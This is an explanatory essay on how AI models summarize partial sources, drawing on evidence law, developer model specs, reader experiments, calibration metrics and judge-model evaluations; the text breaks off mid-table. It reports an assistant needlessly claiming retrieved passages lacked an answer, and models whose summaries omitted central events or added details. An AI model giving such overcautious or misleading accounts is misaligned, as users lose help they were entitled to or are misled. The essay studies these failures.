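Under US Federal Rule of Evidence 106, if one side in a trial introduces part of a statement, the other side can immediately require the introduction of any other part that in fairness belongs with it, instead of waiting for its own turn. The committee that drafted the rule in the 1970s reasoned that material taken out of context can mislead, and that correcting the impression later in the trial may not work. McGlone's research on contextomy, or quoting out of context, supports the second point.

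A 2023 amendment extended the rule to spoken statements that nobody recorded. It also lets a court admit the missing part despite an objection that it is hearsay, meaning a statement made outside the courtroom and offered as evidence that what it asserts is true. According to the committee's note, the rule applies only if the first side created a false impression and the missing part corrects it. The missing part doesn't qualify just because it is relevant or contradicts the quoted part.

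Rule 106's remedy is to supply the missing text, which favors looking for the rest of the source first. The rule's narrow threshold supports reserving warnings for likely distortions. But the comparison is limited, because an opponent at trial who knows the full statement has every reason to bring up what is missing. Someone reading only a model's summary has no such opponent, so the model may be the only one in a position to mention the gap.

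The US Supreme Court considered altered quotations in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991). The psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson had sued over a profile by the journalist Janet Malcolm, saying it attributed words to him that he never spoke, including a description of himself as an "intellectual gigolo". The court held that deliberately changing a speaker's words does not amount to knowing falsehood unless the change materially alters the meaning. It also observed that an exact quotation can distort meaning when taken out of context. Being faithful to a source likewise depends on preserving its meaning.

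*Masson* sets only a minimum standard, because public figures who sue for libel in the United States must show that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A writer who honestly relies on a fragment would usually not be liable under this standard, but could still mislead readers.

Under the voluntary code of ethics of the Society of Professional Journalists, a US association, journalists should provide context and take special care not to misrepresent or oversimplify a story when they promote, preview or summarize it. This applies even when nobody intends to deceive. The code is a good fit for models because it specifically covers summaries, but a journalist can normally read the whole story before previewing it, while a model may have only an excerpt.

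### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's 2025 Spec defines lying by omission as "deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth". A model that received only items 1 to 5 of a list can't deliberately withhold item 9, but it can withhold the fact that it received only five items, which could change the user's understanding just as much. OpenAI also wants the model to be forthright about its knowledge and actions, "especially anything a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential". Someone who uploaded forty pages would be surprised to learn that the model read twenty. Together, these rules make a good case for labeling a summary with how much of the source the model saw.

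Distortion warnings fit better under the Spec's guidance on uncertainty. The Spec says a model should express uncertainty when doing so would or should affect what the user does, especially if the model is very unsure or a mistake would do serious harm. These last two conditions resemble p and L. OpenAI also ranks a confident right answer above a hedged right one, so it recognizes that caveats have a downside.

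Context alone can override the guidance on uncertainty, but only an explicit instruction can override the rule against lying. On this reading, a request for "three bullet points" could justify leaving out a mild warning, but not a label that keeps the user from being misled.

Another rule forbids the model from steering users toward its own agenda, for instance through selective emphasis. The rule applies less clearly to a biased excerpt, because someone else selected the words and the model only passes them on.

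The 2025 Spec does address some kinds of partial input. Its passage on truncated conversations describes the problem but gives the model no instruction. A more useful example is a user who sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. OpenAI wants the model to say that it can't read the label and ask for the name, and counts guessing ibuprofen as a violation. In general, the model should try to fill gaps from files or the web before asking the user, which is close to the policy of looking for the rest of the source first.

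In October 2026, OpenAI replaced this edition with one organized around five values, announcing the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of the values, honesty and transparency, means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). What a model knows surely includes how much of a document it received. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the two editions "philosophically and practically similar".

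In a passage Mowshowitz quotes from the new edition, OpenAI writes that a model which follows instructions only literally fails people in situations they did not anticipate, while one that privately decides what they "really" want risks paternalism. Users don't anticipate, for example, that software will cut off part of a source. A model that tells them about the cut without being asked avoids both faults, because they can then decide whether the missing pages matter.

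Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, reports that the company was moving away from training Claude on a simple list of rules. The constitution treats false impressions as deception even when Claude creates them through technically true statements or selective framing. It also asks Claude to share relevant information by default, although other considerations can outweigh this. A model that writes "The board approved the sale" without knowing about item 9 makes a technically true statement and does not intend the false impression, so the default of sharing relevant information is the better basis for a scope label. Both principles are general, so Claude has to work out what they require when it summarizes an excerpt.

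A written norm does not guarantee that models will follow it. OpenAI admitted in the 2025 edition of the Model Spec that its production models did not yet fully reflect the document. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests that measure how well models follow it.

### Five cases

The four policies give different results in practice, and none of them is best everywhere:

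| Case | Always label | Speak only of likely omissions | Silent unless asked | Look for the rest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's own draft chapter | Harmless clutter | Works | Works, unless software cut the file | Usually pointless |
| Politician's 20-second clip | Honest but weak | Works if there is a clue | Fails | Best |
| Screenshots of abusive messages | Works if tactful | Works if the model needs real evidence | Mostly works | Intrusive |
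| Contract missing a schedule | Too weak | Works | Fails | Best |
| Snippet cited in a research report | Honest, but repetitive | Misses many omissions | Fails | Best |

A novelist who pastes in chapter 3 of a draft and asks for a summary knows that there are other chapters, so the model doesn't need to label the summary as partial or warn that later chapters might change how this one reads. But if the chapter is forty pages long and the model received only twenty-five, it should say so. Otherwise the novelist would take the summary as a report on the whole chapter, and might rewrite an ending that the model never saw. The model should also mention the limit if it affects the answer. If the novelist asks whether the heroine's motive is clear, for example, the model should say that it can judge only from chapter 3, because the motive may be obvious from chapter 1.

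Suppose a user sends a twenty-second video in which a senator says, "We should abolish the state pension," and asks whether she really wants this. The model can't tell from the clip alone, because she may have been quoting an opponent, as Gore was when he spoke about smoking. The model should search first, since public speeches often have transcripts and fact-checkers tend to examine widely shared clips. For the spliced clip of Obama, a search would have found a correction from as early as 2014.

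If the search finds nothing, the model should state that it has only the clip. Whether it should also warn that the clip may be misleading depends on the evidence. The model should be more suspicious if the clip starts mid-sentence or contradicts everything else the senator has said on pensions. Without such a clue, it shouldn't assume a trick merely because the clip is short and political. A mistake could still do great harm, because it would affect the senator and voters as well as the user.

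A model should be most reluctant to warn about missing context in the case of the screenshots. Suppose a user shares six threatening messages from a former partner and asks for a summary to give to a lawyer. Any set of screenshots leaves something out, so a model that warned about every fragment would tell a frightened person that the missing messages might change what these ones mean. The user would reasonably hear this as disbelief. In terms of the rule, s is very large, and p may be small because few missing messages could make "I know where you park" harmless.

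The model can still describe the messages accurately without expressing doubt. It can write that the six messages date from March 3 to March 9 and quote the threats exactly, which tells the lawyer what the summary covers. It can also suggest keeping the full conversation, because the other side may ask for it under Rule 106. Searching the user's phone or accounts for the rest without being asked would be a serious intrusion.

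More caution makes sense if the user wants the model to judge the whole relationship or decide who started a quarrel. Six messages from one person can show that the person made threats, but they are poor evidence of what the other person wrote. In these cases, the model should limit its conclusion to what the messages show, and it can do this without suggesting that the user hid anything.

In the contract case, a tenant pastes in a lease and asks whether they can leave early. Clause 9 allows this with two months' notice, "subject to Schedule 2", but Schedule 2 is missing. That wording shows that the missing text could change the answer, and a mistake might cost the tenant several months' rent. The model should ask for the schedule and, in the meantime, give a provisional answer that includes the condition. The request won't seem like an accusation, since people often forget attachments. Saying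 only "this covers the main body of the lease" would be true but inadequate, because the tenant may not know that schedules often contain the exceptions.

The research report is different because its reader may never have seen the conversation that produced it. An agent might read in a two-line search snippet that a drug reduced symptoms, then cite the page in a report that someone else will use. The snippet may leave out that the effect appeared only in one small group of patients.

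An agent that has seen only a snippet of a page should open the page, which usually takes one more request. If a paywall blocks it, the agent should look for another source or mark the claim as based on a snippet. The mark has to appear in the report itself, because later readers won't see a notice in the chat. If a report would need so many marks that they become tiresome, the agent should open more of its sources before writing. If a main conclusion still depends on a snippet the agent can't check, it should weaken the conclusion or leave it out.

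## How to word the statement and whether readers use it

Once a model has decided to mention a gap, it needs words that help the reader. Suppose a user sends a 30-second clip from a town council meeting and asks whether the library is closing. The clip opens with a council member saying, "So we close the library in March, and it doesn't reopen." The model searches for the rest of the meeting and finds nothing. It summarizes the clip and could add any of these statements:

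| Type | Wording |
|---|---|
| Stock disclaimer | "AI-generated summaries can contain mistakes. Check important information." |
| Vague hedge | "There may be more context that this clip does not show." |
| Specific statement | "I have only a 30-second clip, which seems to start partway through her remarks. Whatever came before 'So' is missing, and it could mean that the library closes only under certain conditions. The town clerk can tell you whether a full recording exists." |

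The disclaimer appears under every summary in the product, whether the input was a clip or a complete book, so it gives the reader no reason to be more careful with this one. It also concerns the model's mistakes, and a summary of this clip may contain none. The hedge does concern the clip, but it would be true of any clip.

The specific statement covers what the model saw, what is missing, what the missing part could change and where to check. It also cites the word "So" as evidence, and the user can replay the clip and decide whether that is a good reason for doubt. Without such a clue, the model should leave out the part about conditions. It also shouldn't guess at a particular condition, such as the loss of a grant, because the reader might remember the guess as something the council member said.

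### Readers who know that evidence is missing

The specific statement takes longer to read than a plain scope label. Experiments on one-sided evidence suggest that the extra words are worth it.

Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave students short accounts of six legal disputes. In one, a drugstore had a union representative arrested for insisting on talking to employees on the shop floor, and he sued for false arrest. Some students read both sides' arguments and voted for one side. Others read some background and only one side's arguments, then estimated how many of 20 fully informed students had voted for the plaintiff. The instructions, and a reminder with every case, made clear that these students had only part of the material.

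The arguments added no facts to the background, so a reader could have guessed much of what the other side would say. Yet students who read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, while those who read only the defendant's predicted 9.5. In a later experiment, which used videos of actors delivering nearly four minutes of argument for each side, the averages were 12.6 and 7.7, a difference of almost a quarter of the jury.

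Students who had read only one side were also slightly more confident, although their predictions were generally less accurate. Each student gave a range that should have contained the true number of votes nine times in ten. The ranges averaged 10.4 votes wide for students who had read one side and 11.1 for those who had read both. Brenner and colleagues think that confidence depends mainly on how consistent the evidence is, and one side's story is more consistent than two conflicting ones. A fragment may likewise seem clear because the complication is in the missing part.

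In the last experiment, half of the students answered an extra question before making their predictions, about whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. The gap between the plaintiff-only and defendant-only predictions was 7.1 votes without the question and 2.7 with it. On average, students rated the unseen arguments as only slightly weaker, so the main problem was probably failing to think about the other side's arguments rather than underrating them.

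In *What You See Is All There Is* (2020), the economist Benjamin Enke found a similar pattern with numbers. He paid people to estimate the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each participant saw one of the six and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. If the guess was "above", the computer showed every remaining number over 100, and added smaller ones only if necessary to show at least three numbers. Participants had to answer questions about the procedure correctly before starting.

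Suppose someone sees 130, guesses "above", and then sees 110, 130 and 150. The four visible numbers average 130. But each of the two hidden numbers must be 50, 70 or 90, so 70 is the best guess for both, and the best estimate of the average is

(130 + 110 + 130 + 150 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110

Many participants averaged only the numbers on the screen, which here would give 130. Among those whose answers followed a stable rule, 87% either corrected fully for the hidden numbers or ignored them completely. An on-screen reminder to consider the hidden numbers cut this neglect by about half. More complicated numbers increased it, apparently because the arithmetic left people less attention for the hidden ones.

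These results suggest that a scope label alone may not be enough. Brenner's students had the equivalent of a label for every case, and their predictions were still biased. Readers who get only a label still have to work out how the missing text might change the conclusion, and many don't. Prompting people to think about the missing material helped in both studies. The model can do this by naming what could change, or by asking a question such as "Was she announcing a decision, or describing what happens if something else fails?"

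Neither study used AI summaries, and Brenner's students had to mark an answer, which takes more thought than reading a sentence. Enke's reminder is closer to a sentence in a summary. In both main designs, the missing evidence favored the opposite conclusion, while the text missing from an ordinary fragment is often harmless. A prompt could therefore make some readers doubt a fair excerpt, and these experiments don't measure how often this would happen.

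### Whether readers respond to hedges

In a 2024 experiment, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Sunnie Kim, Vera Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and answered more accurately. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. This is one reason to prefer "I have only a 30-second clip" to "There may be more context".

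Later work suggests that the effect depends on the language. Neil Rathi, Dan Jurafsky and Kaitlyn Zhou studied five languages in *Humans Overrely on Overconfident Language Models, Across Languages* (2025). Participants were more likely to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English. A developer who tests a warning only in English may overestimate how well it works in other languages.

People also don't reliably feel doubt when an answer is wrong. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) instructed an AI assistant to give false answers to questions about videos, in a definite tone and without hedging. Participants' confidence was stable across the study's three conditions.

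There seems to be no direct test of whether readers stop noticing repeated warnings about partial sources. The nearest evidence is a computer security study by Bonnie Anderson and colleagues (2015), who scanned people's brains while they repeatedly viewed the same security warnings. Activity in visual areas fell sharply after the second viewing, but it fell less when the warnings' appearance varied. Looking at a warning in a scanner differs greatly from acting on one at work, but the result favors specific statements because they change from one summary to the next.

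### When the reader has seen the source

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, found that a wrong summary can change what people remember, so even someone who watched the full event may not catch a misleading summary.

SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports that researchers first asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for factual, neutral summaries of two 25-second animated videos, each showing a car hitting a pedestrian. Of the 20 summaries, 19 left out the collision. On average, the summaries omitted 51.6% of the central details, and 60% of them added something that wasn't in the video. These figures can't serve as general error rates because they come from only two videos and one prompt.

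The models had the complete videos, so a scope label stating that the summary covered the whole clip would have been true. Readers still would not have learned from it that the collision was missing from the summary. They could easily mistake such a label for a promise about what the summary includes.

In the second part of the study, 328 people watched one of the videos and read a summary a day or two later. The researchers had edited some summaries so that a stop sign became a yield sign, or the reverse. When asked which sign they had seen, 83.6% of those who read an accurate summary chose correctly, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one. Guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. People still remembered the video in general, since 96.6% correctly recalled that the accident happened in daylight.

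The Russian article *Faulty AI Summaries Can Distort Memories of Events* (Khusainov, 2026) reports an experiment in which some participants believed that AI had written a summary and others that a professional transcriber had. After a misleading summary, 46.3% of the first group and 43.4% of the second chose correctly, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is a bad sign for stock disclaimers, which often tell readers little more than that AI wrote the text. The comparison tested only a label naming the author, so a specific warning about errors or gaps might do better. The experiment also changed a detail, while a fragment usually misleads by leaving something out, which may affect memory differently.

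Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) tested safeguards in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*. In the study, 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, 24 hours later, an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained false information. The false information impaired people's memory and influenced how they saw the incident. Actively monitoring the report for errors largely reduced the harm, and so did watching body-camera footage. Both safeguards take more effort than reading a caveat. Monitoring resembles Brenner's extra question because it gives the reader a task, and watching the footage is like opening the full source.

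### Placement, length and copying

McGlone found that a false impression can persist after the missing context is restored, so the model should give the warning with the claim instead of in a later message or a note at the bottom, which some readers may not reach. It can put the limit in the same sentence as the claim: "In a 30-second clip that seems to start partway through her remarks, a council member says the library will close in March." The next sentence can say that she may have stated a condition outside the clip.

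Order may matter less for someone who reads everything. Brenner's jurors made similar predictions whichever side's arguments came first. But people often read AI summaries quickly and go no further. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed mock search pages to 2,004 people and found that the summaries affected how they thought about issues (*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*). *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries beside product reviews, cites evidence that people who see AI summaries are less likely to click on the links that follow. A pointer to the full recording is useful, but most readers probably won't follow it, so the statement also needs to say what the recording might change.

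Two or three sentences are usually enough. If the user wants a single line, the model can write, "In a partial clip, a council member says the library will close in March, perhaps conditionally." If the stakes are low and nothing in the clip suggests that missing context would change its meaning, the model may only need to add "in a 30-second clip."

A short statement inside the claim is also more likely to survive when someone copies the summary. A user who emails the answer to a neighbor will probably copy the sentence about the library and leave out the note below it. If the sentence begins "In a partial clip", the neighbor sees that too. But a person can still trim the opening words, and another model that shortens the text may drop them, just as models drop authors' qualifications. When the summary goes to other software, the developer can also store the scope in a separate data field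 sent with it. Someone who copies only the visible text won't get that field, so the sentence should still include the limit.

### Matching the words to the odds

A warning's wording also has to match how likely the fragment is to mislead. If a model writes that missing text "could well" change the meaning, readers need to know roughly how often it does. A calibrated model uses the phrase for fragments that mislead about as often as the phrase suggests.

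To check this, a developer first gives each phrase a probability, then compares the fragments with their full sources and counts how many really misled. The usual overall measure is *expected calibration error*, or ECE:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |fₘ − pₘ|

The sum runs over the phrases. For each phrase m, nₘ is the number of fragments that received it, fₘ is the share of those that misled, and pₘ is the probability the phrase should convey. N is the total number of fragments. Here is an invented example with 200 fragments:

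| Phrase | Intended probability (p) | Fragments (n) | Misled | Observed share (f) | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "might" | 10% | 120 | 6 | 5% | 0.03 |
| "could well" | 40% | 60 | 12 | 20% | 0.06 |
| "probably" | 75% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 0.01 |

The ECE is 0.10, so the phrases were off by 10 percentage points on average. Most of the error comes from "could well", which the model used for fragments that misled only one time in five. The result for "probably" is less certain, because a 10-point gap across 20 fragments could easily be due to chance.

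All three phrases overstated the danger, which can lead the model to warn when it shouldn't. Under the earlier decision rule, which uses invented numbers, a warning that casts doubt on the person who shared the text is worth giving only if the fragment has more than a 9.3% chance of misleading. The model would give that warning for fragments it rates at 10%, although only 5% of them mislead.

A low ECE doesn't show that the warnings are useful. In this example, 31 of the 200 fragments misled. A model that gave every one of them the same 15.5% chance would have an ECE of zero but would not help anyone tell the dangerous fragments from the rest. A developer therefore also needs to measure whether stronger warnings go with misleading fragments. One option is Yule's Y, which is 0 when two yes-or-no properties are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly:

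Y = (√(ad) − √(bc)) / (√(ad) + √(bc))

If "could well" and "probably" count as strong warnings, the model gave strong warnings for a = 25 misleading fragments and b = 55 fair ones, but not for c = 6 misleading and d = 114 fair ones. Yule's Y is about 0.49, so the model's wording helps distinguish misleading fragments from fair ones even though it exaggerates the risk. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) uses ECE for models' numerical confidence and Yule's Y for verbal confidence.

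Research on question answering suggests that models may not use such phrases consistently. In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025), Jiayu Liu and colleagues measured how often a model was right when it used a given phrase, such as "fairly confident". The rates were fairly stable across similar questions but inconsistent when the kind of question changed. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou studied five languages and found that models often expressed certainty in wrong answers in all of them. A developer should therefore test warnings about fragments separately, and probably for each kind of document.

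Readers also disagree about what the phrases mean. One reader may take "could well" to mean 30% and another 70%. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) found that further training made models' verbal confidence more reliable, but it scored each hedge by people's average interpretation, which hides large differences between individuals. The model can reduce the harm by giving its evidence, as in the library example, so that the reader doesn't depend entirely on the hedge.

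If the phrases are too strong, a developer may be able to change them after the model has written its answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a phrase list for this purpose. One language model generates hedging expressions, and another puts each into 20 sentences about things nobody can verify, so that the confidence scores depend on the wording and not on known facts. Each expression gets a range of confidence values instead of a single number. In the invented example, the developer could replace "could well" with an expression that people usually take to mean about 20%.

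## How to test whether a fragment was handled well

A paired test gives a developer the two things needed to check whether phrases like "could well" match the odds: fragments that someone has already compared with their full sources, and evidence of what readers conclude from the model's summaries.

### A paired test

The tester starts with complete documents and makes the cuts, so the missing text is always at hand:

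1. Collect full sources of several kinds, such as minutes, contracts, speeches and research papers. Many should be unpublished. A model that remembers Darwin's chapter may describe his sentence on the eye fairly without having handled the fragment well.
2. Cut two fragments of similar length from each source, one that changes its apparent meaning and one that doesn't. In the charity's minutes, items 1 to 5 leave out what became of the hall, while items 5 to 9 include it.
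3. Show the fragment to one group of people and the full source to another, and ask both groups the same question, such as "Is the hall being sold?" Nobody should read both versions, since someone who has read item 9 can't set it aside.
4. Ask the model for a summary of the fragment. Show only the summary to a third group and ask them the question too.
5. Compare the answers. The fragment misleads if its readers tend to reach a conclusion that readers of the full source reject. The model handled it well if few readers of the summary reach that conclusion and the summary is faithful to the fragment.

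In an invented example, 18 of 20 people who read only items 1 to 5 think the sale is going ahead, compared with 1 of 20 who read all eleven items and 6 of 20 who read only the summary. The fragment raised the share of mistaken readers by 85 percentage points and the summary raised it by 25, so the model prevented about 70% of the harm. If the tester also shows people the same summary without its warning, the difference gives an estimate of r, the share of harm that a warning averts, which the earlier decision rule had to assume.

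The tester needs readers because a cut that looks damaging may not mislead anyone. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes a simpler standard for fact-checking, under which missing context matters only if adding it would change the verdict from true to false or the reverse. That standard is too narrow for summaries. "The board approved the sale" is still true after item 9, but item 9 changes what the reader concludes.

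Some of the test documents should be complete, including a few that end abruptly or mention an appendix that never existed. A model that warns that these are incomplete is reacting to surface signs. The tester should also report results separately for cuts that leave a clue and cuts that don't, such as the one after the first chunk of the staff handbook.

### Counting the warnings

Suppose a tester collects 1,000 fragments, 80 of them misleading, and records whether each model gives a distortion warning for each fragment. *Precision* is the share of warnings that concern misleading fragments, *recall* is the share of misleading fragments that get a warning, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of fair fragments that get one.

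| Model | Warnings | Misleading fragments caught | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always warns | 1,000 | 80 | 8% | 100% | 100% | 8% |
| Warns selectively | 200 | 60 | 30% | 75% | 15% | 84% |
| Never warns | 0 | 0 | – | 0% | 0% | 92% |

The selective model's false-alarm rate is its 140 mistaken warnings divided by the 920 fair fragments. A tester who counted only correct decisions would choose the model that never warns, because most fragments are fair, while one who measured only recall would choose the model that always warns.

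Even with 1,000 fragments, only 80 are misleading, so the selective model's true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 83%. Adding more misleading fragments would narrow that range, but it would also make precision look better than it would in ordinary use.

No published test seems to combine these steps. *What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, testing whether a news preview, made up of a headline and picture, gives a different impression from the full article. A language model wrote down what a reader would understand from the preview, then from the article, and judged whether the difference was substantial. Li and colleagues kept only previews on which Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 agreed. The resulting dataset has 6,000 previews, half of them misleading. Three people checked the 1,000 in the test set and agreed with over 94% of the labels.

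The models under test saw both the preview and the article, so they were doing the grader's job instead of working from a fragment. The last column below estimates their precision if only 8% of previews were misleading and their other rates stayed the same:

| Model | Misleading previews caught | False-alarm rate | Precision in the test | Precision at 8% misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42% | 5% | 89% | 42% |
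| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 71% | 32% | 69% | 16% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76% | 4% | 96% | 62% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained for the task | 88% | 16% | 84% | 32% |

The trained model caught more misleading previews than the other models, but in ordinary use about two thirds of its warnings would be wrong. The "Thinking" model, which reasons at length before answering, often treated harmless differences as misleading. The real share of correct warnings would probably be even lower, because Li and colleagues left out the previews on which the two labeling models disagreed.

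### Metrics that see only the input

Many automatic metrics calculate the share of a summary's claims that the model's input supports. If the model is given only items 1 to 5, a summary with four supported claims about the meeting scores 100%, even if it leaves readers certain that the sale is going ahead. If the model adds "A later item may have changed this decision", the metric may count this as a fifth, unsupported claim and lower the score to 80%, much as RAGAS penalized admissions of ignorance in Mohammadi's pilot. A developer who used this score to choose between models would favor the one that left out the warning, even though its summary is less honest.

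A better judge model can't make up for missing text. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. On a set of labeled claims, the judges' balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source text and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad items a judge flags and the share of good items it leaves alone, so guessing would score 0.5.

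One example shows that caution can also be wrong. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved did not give enough information. A judge that saw only this answer checked it three times and found nothing wrong. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A grader therefore needs the fragment to catch needless caveats, as well as the full source to catch misleading confidence.

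Kumar and colleagues also found that giving judges only the 11% of the source most relevant to the claims preserved 98% of the judges' ability to find errors. That shortcut is risky for fragments. The passage most similar to a claim about the sale is item 4, which supports the claim, and a grader that never receives item 9 lacks the same information as the model it is grading. Giving the judge a correct reference summary is risky too. On news summaries, adding one beside the article removed 82% of the precision that the article had provided, perhaps because a good summary can differ from the reference.

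### Judges that miss omissions

A judge with the full source can still miss what a summary leaves out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in medicine, where AI "scribes" turn recorded consultations into clinical notes. In three published audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the scribes' errors. Developers often check these notes with a judge model that also reads the transcript.

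Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes, each consisting of a complete note and a copy with one error. They removed the main statement of a fact in 298 pairs and added or altered something in the other 202. All 98 of the clinicians' own notes that they audited differed materially from the transcripts, so to get complete notes, they listed the facts in each transcript and repaired the notes to match. Of 126 attempts to delete a fact entirely, 44% failed a check, mostly because the fact remained elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

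The study tested eight judge designs. They differed in whether the judge checked only that the transcript supported the note or also that the note was complete, whether it answered yes or no or gave a score out of 10, and whether it answered once or eight times. The main measure was how often a judge scored the flawed note below the complete one, with ties counted as half, so guessing would give 0.5. The designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the flawed note contained added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it left something out.

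In practice, a judge sees one note and has no complete copy to compare it with. The best score-based design flagged 8.3% of notes with omissions and 6.5% of complete notes, a difference that could be chance. The best yes-or-no design flagged 42.3% of notes with omissions, but also 32.1% of complete ones.

Changing the instructions, the answer format or the number of votes didn't produce a usable detector. One judge's prompt stated that omissions were not errors, but deleting that line didn't help. Telling the judge to report omissions raised the share it caught from 13.1% to 25.6%, but it also flagged 12.1% of complete notes. Fox and colleagues also had software rewrite the prompts automatically, and the apparent improvements disappeared on new consultations. Their explanation, close to the one Fu and colleagues gave for deleted lines, is that an omission leaves the judge nothing in the text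 to point to.

Splitting the task into small checks worked better. In one method, a model lists the important facts from the transcript without seeing the note. A second step removes weak entries and grades how serious each omission would be. A judge then decides whether each fact appears in the note, and the software flags the note if any critical fact is missing. The other method puts similar instructions into a single prompt, produced by the automatic rewriting, and gives the judge room to reason.

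| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate check of each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 |
| Single prompt with room to reason | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 |

The single prompt catches more, but it returns only a score, while the separate checks show which fact is missing. The list of facts alone accounted for about a third of the improvement. On a smaller set of pairs, giving a judge the list raised its score on omissions from 0.570 to 0.634. Making it also give a verdict on each fact raised that to 0.786. Giving an ordinary judge room to reason raised its score only to 0.670.

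How the software combines the verdicts also affects how many omissions it catches. A typical note had about 38 facts to check, so one missing fact barely changed the average. Flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6% of omissions, while using a cutoff on the average caught 7.6%. Both methods wrongly flagged 2.1% of complete notes.

Both methods still miss most omissions. They did worst when another part of the note restated the deleted fact: one method caught none of these 57 cases and the other caught 4. These omissions are milder, but a reader who checks only the relevant heading would still miss the fact. The separate checks were also poor at detecting added content, so a developer would need another judge to detect it.

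The results vary with the judge and the notes. A Gemini model showed the same gap between added and missing content, but with an ordinary prompt it flagged about 20% of notes with omissions and 2% of complete ones. On real notes from three commercial scribes, the single prompt flagged 85% of notes with a confirmed omission and 44% of notes in which earlier reviewers had found nothing. So a threshold set on constructed errors has to be reset before use. Fox and colleagues work for a company that sells evaluation tools, and they designed the first method themselves. They have released their prompts and the constructed notes for others to check.

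### Grading with the full source

The grader in a paired test is in the same position as these judges, because it has the full source and has to notice what a summary lacks. Asking it "Is this summary misleading?" will probably miss many failures. The tester can ask narrower questions instead. For a summary of items 1 to 5, these could be:

- Does the summary state or imply that the sale is going ahead?
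- Does it make clear that it covers only items 1 to 5?
- Does it mention that the result of the valuation is missing?

The third question differs from a check on a clinical note. A scribe that had the whole transcript should have included the missing fact, but a model that received only items 1 to 5 can't report item 9. The grader should credit the model for limiting its claim. The grader should also check where the caveat appears. Otherwise, the grader might pass a summary that reports the sale in the first line and mentions the valuation only in the last.

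The tester should use judges from more than one company, because changing the judge changed the comparison between models in Mohammadi's pilot. The tester should also compare the judges' verdicts with readers' answers on a sample.

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, measure omissions without asking a judge for an opinion. They change one fact in the source, S, to make an altered version, S′, and calculate how this affects the probability that a language model assigns to the same summary, Y:

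Δ = ℓ(Y | S) − ℓ(Y | S′)

Here ℓ is the average log-probability of the summary's tokens. If the summary includes the fact, changing the source should make the summary less likely, so Δ should be large. If the summary omits the fact, Δ should be close to zero.

On 80 pairs of meeting summaries, this method scored between 0.764 and 0.825 with four models, compared with 0.640 for the best alternative. The score is the chance that the method ranks a summary with the omission as more suspicious than one without it. But rewording a fact without changing its meaning also affected the probabilities. When Karkehabadi and colleagues corrected for this in a simpler version of the method, the score fell to between 0.591 and 0.624. The method would also give little or no credit for the warning "a later item may have changed this", because that is true whatever item 9 contains.

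### Detecting half-truths

Fact-checkers have a similar problem with *half-truths*, which are accurate claims that leave out decisive context. An early study, *Beware of deception* (2023), defined a half-truth as a partly true statement that intentionally omits important details. A model summarizing a fragment can produce a half-truth unintentionally, so it is more useful here to define half-truths by their effect.

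In *The Missing Parts*, Tang, Wang and Tung (2025) call information omitted from a claim *critical hidden evidence* if revealing it would significantly change how plausible the claim's implied message is. Their dataset, PolitiFact-Hidden, contains 14,994 political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each comes with a statement of what the claim implies and sentences of evidence, labeled by whether the claim already presents them.

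The TRACER method reviews the verdict of an existing fact-checking program. It separates the evidence a claim presents from the evidence it omits, infers the implied message, and lists the assumptions that message depends on. If the omitted evidence undermines an important assumption, the program re-evaluates its verdict. For example, the original program rated the claim "Under the Obama economy, utility bills are higher" as true because bills had risen. TRACER inferred that the speaker was blaming Obama's policies, found evidence that rates had risen faster under George W. Bush, and changed the rating to half-true.

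Tang and colleagues added TRACER to two programs and tested them on 2,000 claims, of which 406 were half-true:

| Program | Precision on half-truths | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
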